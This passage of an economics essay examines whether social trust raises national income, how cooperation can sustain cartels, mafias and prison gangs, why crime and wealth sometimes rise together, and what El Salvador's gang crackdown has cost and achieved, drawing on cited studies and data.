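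For 1935, French Americans were 4 percentage points more likely than Swedish Americans to trust others. For 2000, they were nearly 5 points less likely to trust others than the 1935 group of Swedish Americans, while Swedish Americans had become more trusting. Across the 24 countries and regions, changes in inherited trust accounted for more than two fifths of the differences in how much incomes changed.

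Algan and Cahuc then estimated how much richer each country would have been in 2000 with Sweden's level of inherited trust. The gain was 6% for the United Kingdom, 7% for Germany, 11% for France, 17% for Italy, 59% for Mexico and 69% for Russia. For Africa, which they treated as a single country, it was 546%. They measured income in dollars, so a point of trust adds the same number of dollars everywhere. An extra $1,000 is a small percentage gain for a rich country but doubles an income of $1,000. The African figure is therefore not credible as a forecast. In an earlier column, based on different years, they wrote only that the gain there would be more than 100%.

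The historical data are also thin. Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, accept the link with growth but warn that most of the 1935 estimates come from very small samples. Algan and Cahuc included any country of origin with more than 15 respondents. In a sample of 16, the share who trust others will miss the true share by 12 points or more about a third of the time, by chance. Twelve points is three times the gap between French and Swedish Americans. Emigrants may also have differed from the people who stayed behind, as Nowrasteh and Forrester argue. Inherited trust in 2000 correlates with trust in the home countries, but it accounts for only 19% of the differences between them.

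Eder (2018), in *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, found a more serious problem in the dates. For 2000, the emigrants could have left as late as 1975, but Algan and Cahuc adjusted for each country's income in about 1930. Growth between 1930 and 1975 would have made a country richer in 2000 and could also have made its people more trusting. When Eder used consistent dates, the effect of trust on income was neither statistically significant nor large. Algan and Cahuc had also run a version with a gap of at least 50 years, which might have avoided this problem, but Eder found errors in it, and correcting them removed the result.

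### Does prosperity create trust?

In another VoxEU column, Brueckner, Chong and Gradstein ask instead whether getting richer makes a country's people more trusting. When the world price of oil rises, countries that export it get richer and countries that import it get poorer, whether or not their citizens trust each other. Using these price changes and six rounds of the World Values Survey, they estimate that a 1% rise in national income makes a person about one percentage point more likely to trust others.

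They suggest that prosperity may be a sign that other people are trustworthy. It may also make people more willing to trust, since a richer person loses relatively less by being cheated and so needs less confidence in a partner. But the estimate is too large to apply to ordinary growth. By that estimate, a country growing 2% a year would go from a trust score of 30% to more than 50% within ten years. In Roth's 75 countries, trust rose by an average of only 0.7 points over the years the data cover.

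In *The trust paradox*, Sarracino and Slater (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with data from 1981 to 2017. Rich countries trust more than poor ones, but within a country, trust tends to fall as income grows. They estimated that a 1% rise in income per person lowers the trust score by about 0.18 points. In the United States, trust fell from 44% to 33% between 1973 and 2017 while the country grew much richer.

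To separate cause from effect, Sarracino and Slater used only the part of growth that they could predict from exports and capital per worker. This works only if exports and capital don't affect trust except through growth. Exports might affect it in other ways, for example if a trade boom draws people away from the towns where they know everyone.

They blame inequality. When incomes were more unequal than usual for a country, 1% growth went with a fall in trust of 0.12 points, compared with 0.05 points when incomes were less unequal. But the second estimate is so imprecise that the two may not differ. The relationship was clear only in high-income countries. In low-income countries, growth went with a slight rise in trust, which could easily have been chance. Oil windfalls and decades of industrial growth may affect trust differently, so both findings could be correct for the countries and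 periods studied.

### Can people trust too much?

Roth compared trust scores with growth over the following five years in 75 countries from 1980 to 2019. Measuring trust before growth reduces the problem of reverse causation, though people who expect their country to prosper may already be more trusting. Growth was fastest when the trust score was about 44%. The table shows what Roth's estimates imply for a rise of 10 points.

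| Rise in trust score | Change in annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **From 10% to 20%** | +0.8 |
| **From 30% to 40%** | +0.3 |
| **From 60% to 70%** | −0.5 |

Roth suggests several reasons why very high trust might slow growth. People who trust each other find it easier to organise lobbies that block reform, they may grow complacent, and they can collude to get around rules that benefit everyone. In the shop game, people who trust too much lose money by investing with cheats, but that explanation doesn't fit Denmark or Norway, where lost wallets are usually returned.

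The evidence that too much trust harms growth is weaker than the evidence that low trust goes with slow growth. Only ten of the 75 countries averaged above 44%, and all of them are rich. Roth's poster on the study shows that two other statistical methods put the best level of trust at about 33%. Roth estimated trust where surveys were missing, and the sample leaves out 31 countries classed as neither democracies nor market economies. Some scores also changed a great deal, such as Greece's, which fell from 50% in 1985 to 10% in 2015. Part of that drop may be measurement error of the kind that Nowrasteh and Forrester suspect in Iran.

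### Where the link disappears, and where it holds

Nowrasteh and Forrester also tested the link inside the United States, which avoids comparing survey answers across countries. They compared nine regions from 1972 to 2016 and found no relationship between trust and income growth. This is weak evidence against an effect, as they partly concede, because nine regions are very few and errors in measuring trust push the estimate towards zero. An earlier study by Oguzhan Dincer and Eric Uslaner did find a link across US states in the 1990s, though Nowrasteh and Forrester criticise its methods. Americans also share a currency and federal courts, so they may depend less on trusting each other.

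A broader criticism is that nobody has found a cause of differences in trust that affects income only through trust. The slave trade, for example, may have reduced trust in Africa and also harmed its economies directly. Comparing each country with its own past removes such direct effects only if they stay constant over time.

In *Social trust and patterns of growth*, Bjørnskov (2022) defends the survey question because the answers match wallet returns and some laboratory behaviour. He studies 64 countries between 1977 and 2017 to see which part of growth goes with trust. Productivity, or output from the same workers and equipment, grew faster in trusting countries, but their stocks of machines, buildings and education did not. This fits the idea that firms in trusting countries spend less on guards, lawyers and inspections. It fits less well with the shop game, where trust leads people to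 invest more.

Bjørnskov argues that if growth were creating trust, trust would be correlated with every part of growth, not just productivity. This is reasonable, but productivity may be the part of growth that makes people more trusting. On two of Bjørnskov's measures of institutions, trust mattered most where courts and regulation were poor, and its effect was no longer clear in countries with about as much regulatory freedom as Germany. If these results hold, trust and good courts can partly replace each other.

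### Northern and southern Italy

Northern and southern Italians live under the same laws but differ in trust and income, which makes them useful to compare. In the 1950s the political scientist Edward Banfield visited a poor southern village and blamed its poverty on "amoral familism", the habit of serving the family and ignoring the common good. The political scientist Robert Putnam later linked the north's greater trust and civic spirit to its better government and greater wealth. Neither account shows whether southerners care less about others or expect less of them.

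Maria Bigoni and several colleagues tested this with ordinary residents of two northern and two southern Italian provinces. In *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?* (2016), southerners cooperated less than northerners, even though everyone faced the same rules and the same sums of money. *At the Root of the North–South Cooperation Gap in Italy* (2019) separated preferences from beliefs. It found that northerners and southerners cared about others to a similar degree, but southerners expected less cooperation and were more reluctant to take a risk that depended on another person's behaviour.

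The experiments therefore point mainly to beliefs, and they count against Banfield's explanation. In the shop example, a northerner who thinks 85% of people are honest invests, but an equally honest southerner who puts the share at 70% does not. The southerner's pessimism may be accurate, since organised crime gives people good reason to be wary. It cost Apulia and Basilicata about 16% of their output. But if mistrust comes from beliefs, it could change faster than people's characters do, for instance after a few years of reliable courts.

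### Direction and size

The case that trust raises income rests on a sound mechanism, a correlation that varies a good deal between studies, and a link with productivity. The most ambitious attempt to prove that trust raises income failed when Eder corrected it. There is also evidence that income affects trust, but researchers disagree about whether growth raises or lowers it. Good courts and low crime may raise both trust and income, which would make the two correlated even if neither affected the other.

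If the whole correlation is causal, 10 more points of trust would make a country about 27% richer after thirty years by Knack and Keefer's estimate. Bjørnskov's estimate implies only 6%, because an extra 1% of productivity over five years is 0.2% a year. Ten points is a big change, since a typical country in Roth's data varied by about 4 points around its own average. By these estimates, a 4-point rise would make a country 2% to 10% richer over thirty years, but if Eder is right, the gain could be close to zero.

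## Where crime and wealth come apart

The threats that keep merchants honest can also keep thieves loyal to each other, so cooperation isn't always good for the people around it. The argument that crime and poverty are one problem depends on the assumption that it is.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Suppose three cloth sellers at the fair agree to keep prices high and together make a profit of 60 a year, or 20 each. Any of them could undercut the others slightly and take the whole 60 once, after which competition would leave all three with no profit. Keeping to the agreement is worth 20/(1 − δ) to each seller, so the cartel holds if δ is at least two thirds. With five sellers, δ must be at least 0.8. The sellers gain from this cooperation, but their customers lose more, because some of them go without cloth they would have bought at the lower price.

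Governments try to make cooperation within cartels fail. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has given automatic immunity to the first firm that reports a cartel not yet under investigation, if the firm meets certain conditions. The offer is meant to put firms in the position of Tucker's two prisoners.

The Mafia's code of silence discourages members from accepting such offers. A member who confesses may get a shorter sentence, but he can expect his associates to kill him. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the Mafia's main business is selling protection to people who can't rely on each other or on the courts. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder expects the butcher to cheat him and knows that the butcher expects the same of him, so both pay a man called Peppe a share of the price to guarantee the deal. Peppe does much the same job as the town's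 inspector, but he would lose his income if breeders and butchers began to trust each other.

David Skarbek's *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) describes a similar arrangement in California's prisons. When the prisons were small, inmates knew each other's reputations. As the prisons grew, gangs took over making the drug trade reliable. Each gang answers for its members' debts, so a dealer can sell on credit to a stranger if he knows the stranger's gang. Gangs also try to prevent riots, because guards respond by locking prisoners in their cells, which stops trade.

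Repeated dealings and shared reputations can make both crime and honesty profitable. The best argument that crime still makes places poorer is that outsiders usually lose more than the criminals gain. If so, a place under criminal rule should be poor even when it is orderly. El Salvador is a good test because its two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled some neighbourhoods and not others nearby. In *Gangs, Labor Mobility, and Development*, Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi found that households in gang territory had $350 a month less income than households just outside it, in a sample where the average was $625. The gap did not exist before the gangs arrived. Residents of gang territory were also 12 percentage points less likely to work in a firm with at least 100 employees.

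The gangs restricted people's movements, which kept many in low-paid jobs near home. According to NBER's *Gang Culture and Economic Development*, a summary of the same research, differences in violence, schools or hospitals don't explain the gap.

Peace between gangs can make things worse for their victims. Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer (2023), in *Gangs, Truce and their Effects on Firms*, studied a truce between El Salvador's main gangs. Firms more exposed to it cut their workforce by 2%. The economists argue that the truce increased the punishment firms could expect from gangs, and that this hurt firms more than the fall in violence helped them. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what a homicide count would suggest.

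These results support the first premise, that people produce less when they expect others to take what they make. They also show that the conclusion holds only when cooperation includes the people it affects.

### Punishing people into a loss

Groups can also enforce rules that harm their own members. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the return on contributions in the public goods game. Each unit in the common fund paid 0.2 to each of the four players, or 0.8 in total, so giving nothing was best for each player and for the group.

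People contributed 0.7 units a round on average without punishment and 3.4 when they could punish each other. The extra contributions alone cost each person 10.8 units over twenty rounds (2.7 × 0.2 × 20). As in the ordinary game, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it. Players didn't know who had punished them, so revenge is an unlikely motive, and most said they had punished for the sake of fairness or to increase contributions.

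The researchers then showed the instructions to other people and paid them for correctly guessing how most participants would judge each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Some also saw the record of a real group, and those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate. Punishment therefore seems to preserve the rule against giving nothing as well as enforce it.

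Participants probably brought the rule from situations in which contributing helps. They noticed the harm, because they contributed more (5.6 units with punishment) when the fund paid back exactly what they put in. In real life, a group may also notice its losses over years and drop the rule, but an experiment of twenty rounds is too short to show this. Even so, a community's willingness to punish is not evidence that its rules make it richer. The argument also requires that people can question a rule without being punished for it.

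### Poor and peaceful, rich and violent

Some poor countries are safer than richer ones, so crime and poverty are not one problem in the simplest sense. The table gives approximate figures for 2022 from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Bank.

| Country | Homicides per 100,000 people | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| **India** | 3 | $2,400 |
| **Indonesia** | under 1 | $4,800 |
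| **South Africa** | 45 | $6,500 |
| **Trinidad and Tobago** | 40 | $20,000 |
| **The Bahamas** | 31 | $32,000 |

Police in poor countries miss some killings, but bad records can't plausibly account for the gap between Indonesia and South Africa.

Crime and income have also risen together. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person in the United States grew by more than 60%, while the homicide rate doubled from about 5 to about 10 per 100,000 and recorded robberies per person quadrupled. In England and Wales, recorded crime more than tripled while incomes grew by about half. In the 1990s the US homicide rate fell by over 40%, and incomes kept growing.

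Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson offered an explanation in 1979 for why crime can rise as a society gets richer. More people were spending the day away from home, which left houses empty, and valuable goods had become easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 in 1970. Their account fits the farming model of Murphy and colleagues, in which people compare what producers keep with what thieves can take. If growth raises what a producer makes from 10 to 15 but raises what a thief can take from 6 to 12, the share of thieves needed to push the economy into widespread theft falls from 40% to 20%.

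On this reply, theft falls when honest work pays better relative to stealing, and a country's average income is a poor guide to that ratio. That saves the argument, but a theory that allows crime to rise or fall with growth gets no support from either pattern. Crime can also explain only a small part of the income differences between countries. Goldfajn and Valdés cite an estimate that cutting Latin America's homicides to the global average would make the region about 16% richer after thirty years. People in the Bahamas earn about 13 times as much as people in India.

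### Anger and drink

Many killers aren't trying to gain anything. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang studied 588 killings in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952. The killer, the victim or both had been drinking in nearly two thirds of them, and more than a third began with something as minor as an insult or a shove. A theory in which offenders weigh future losses seems to explain little about such cases.

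The theory can be applied to drink. In the earlier example, the sober thief had a δ of 0.75 and stood to lose future earnings worth 6,000 to him. If drink cuts his δ to 0.2 for an evening, the same earnings are worth only 500 to him. Threats aimed at him will fail that evening, but the threat of losing a licence can still deter the bar's owner, who is sober. In 2002 the Brazilian city of Diadema, where many bars had stayed open all night, ordered bars to close at 11 p.m. Duailibi and colleagues estimated in 2007 that this prevented almost nine murders a month.

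Some angry violence is also useful. Where no court protects his animals, a herdsman may deter thieves with a reputation for violent revenge, which is more convincing if he responds even to small insults. Abbink and colleagues mention cultures of honour that demand such responses, often with disastrous escalation. Reliable courts would remove much of the need for this reputation, although men in Philadelphia still killed each other over insults when the city had courts.

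The second premise, that people offend more when honest work pays less, therefore applies best to theft, fraud and organised violence. The first premise is less affected, because violence keeps people at home and makes shops close early, whatever its cause.

### El Salvador since 2022

A state can also reduce crime by force, without making cooperation more worthwhile. In El Salvador, for example, homicides fell from 6,656 in 2015 (106.3 per 100,000 people) to 82 in 2025 (1.3 per 100,000), according to Delgado's *From World's Most Dangerous Nation to Safest in the Americas* (2026).

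Most of that fall came before the crackdown. President Nayib Bukele took office in June 2019, and by 2021 the rate had fallen to about 18 per 100,000. In December 2021 the US Treasury accused two of Bukele's officials of negotiating a secret truce with the gangs, which the government denied. Then, in March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of exception, which let the security forces arrest people without a warrant, and it doubled the penalty for gang membership to 40 years. The number of prisoners rose from 40,000 to 100,000 by December.

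Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*, estimated the crackdown's effect on homicides. They compared El Salvador with a synthetic version built from data on Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico, the method Pinotti used for southern Italy. The two had similar homicide rates until the crackdown, when the real quarterly rate fell about 80%, from 5.2 to 1.0 per 100,000 people, while the synthetic one stayed near 5. A second comparison, between districts in El Salvador and Honduras, gave a reduction of 48%, or 55% using the plain homicide rate instead of its logarithm.

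Santos and colleagues attribute about half of the 48% fall in homicides to mass detention. They found that 1% more detentions went with 0.15% fewer homicides, and multiplied this by the 150% rise in detentions. That overstates the effect, because a relationship of this kind compounds. Compounding gives a fall of about 13%, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest might come from deterrence, soldiers on the streets or gangs losing the ability to organise.

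Street robbery fell by 29%, but the researchers found no measurable effect on assault, car theft or other theft. They conclude that the policy worked by removing certain offenders and did not deter people generally. We would expect little effect on assault if much of it comes from anger. Homicide stayed low through 2023, although monthly detentions had returned to their old level by the end of 2022. This resembles the lasting change that Kleiman predicted, but most of the people arrested in 2022 were still in prison, which would also keep homicide low.

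If gangs had been the main obstacle to growth, growth should have risen sharply. Frank Muci, a fellow at the London School of Economics, examines this in Economics Observatory's *The development challenge in El Salvador* (2026). The table combines his figures with central bank data on foreign investment reported in Diario Co Latino's *Inversión extranjera cae 54% afirma César Villalona* (2026).

| | Before | After |
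|---|---|---|
| **Annual growth in income per person** | 2.2% (before the pandemic) | 2.8% (since the pandemic) |
| **Total investment, share of GDP** | 15–18% (before Bukele) | 23% (latest) |
| **Foreign direct investment** | $487 million (first half of 2025) | $226 million (first half of 2026) |

The extra growth is 0.6 percentage points a year, which is close to earlier estimates. Pinotti put the damage from organised crime at about 0.6 points a year, and Goldfajn and Valdés cite 0.5 for Latin America. It is much less than the gain from halving homicides would be if the IMF's estimate of up to 30% more output applied to a whole country.

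Money sent home by Salvadorans abroad may also explain some of the gain. Muth (2026), in *The Salvadoran economy is growing, but not blasting off*, notes that these payments make up 28% of GDP and rose by almost 18% in 2025. The increase was worth about 4% of GDP, about as much as the economy's growth of 3.9% that year. But these payments grew by only 3.8% in the first eight months of 2026, and the United Nations' regional economic commission still raised its forecast for the economy's growth that year from 3.9% to 4.5%, according to The Rio Times' *ECLAC Raises El Salvador Forecast to 4.5%* (2026). Tourism has grown from about 6.4% of GDP to roughly 14% in five years, which is hard to imagine with gangs in control of the streets. Growth of around 4% is still ordinary for Central America.

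### What the order costs

El Salvador's government had detained 93,000 people by October 2026, about one in 69 of the country's 6.4 million inhabitants. Prosecutors had won just over 10,500 convictions, so nearly 90% of the detained had received no verdict, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 people. Socorro Jurídico, a legal aid group, believes a third of the detained are innocent, which would be about one inhabitant in 200.

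The courts have corrected few of these mistakes. Judges acquitted 244 people, one for every 43 convictions. Human rights groups report more than 500 deaths in prison from all causes. That is about 110 a year, more than the number of homicides the police counted in the whole country in 2025. According to DPLF's *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026), a group of international jurists found reasonable grounds to believe that the state is committing crimes against humanity, including torture and murder. Amnesty International (2026) also documents arrests without a warrant or prior investigation.

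Wrongful detention is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence. Suppose police detain 60% of a neighbourhood's gang members and 20% of the young men who never joined. Joining the gang then raises a man's risk of detention by 40 percentage points. The police could deter him just as well by detaining 40% of gang members and nobody else.

The best defence of the one-problem argument is that investors may fear what the government will do next. The legislature has replaced the judges of the constitutional court and repeatedly renewed the state of exception. Muci warns that a government able to act this freely against gangs can do the same to firms and contracts, so investors may hold back from building factories they can't move. This is the problem of the king who robs one group at a time. The fall in foreign investment fits the warning, but half a year's figures are weak evidence, and total investment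 has risen.

Colombia reduced violence by negotiation instead. Martín Mayoral and Rivera Lasso estimated how its economy would have grown without the peace process. They found that actual growth was faster than this estimate from 2013, soon after the government began peace talks with the largest guerrilla army. The final agreement came only in 2016, so the early gains would have to come from the talks and people's expectations of them.

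El Salvador supports a modest version of the first premise, since growth improved somewhat after the gangs lost power. But the fall in crime there doesn't prove that cooperation is now in people's interest, because prisoners can't steal or kill outside prison, whatever they expect from future dealings.

### Who gets the gains

A society can be peaceful and honest while many of its members have very little. Suppose a landowner and a porter produce 10 a year together, and the porter could make 3 alone on his own plot. He could also steal 6 once, after which the landowner would never hire him again. If δ is 0.75, stealing is worth 15 in present value (6 now and 3 a year from then on), so the porter is honest at any wage of at least 3.75. Total income is 10 and there is no theft whether the wage is 3.75 or 9. The folk theorem allows both wages and doesn't predict which one will occur.

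Better policing can lower the porter's share. If the town builds a jail and catches every thief, a porter who steals gets only the 6 he takes, because he has no income afterwards. The landowner can then cut the wage to just above 3, since the porter would go back to his plot for anything less. Theft is still zero and total income is still 10, but the porter is poorer.

Unequal arrangements also break down more easily, which gives the powerful some reason to share. If δ falls to 0.6, the porter on 3.75 begins to steal, while a porter on 5 would stay honest until δ fell below one third. The high homicide rate in South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world, is consistent with this, although one country proves little. A landowner who can afford enough guards does not have this reason to share.

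So less crime and more wealth may go together without the poor gaining anything. The philosopher John Rawls made a related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he denied that distributing goods according to each person's power to threaten others is a conception of justice. The theory of repeated games can show that an arrangement will last, but not that it is fair.
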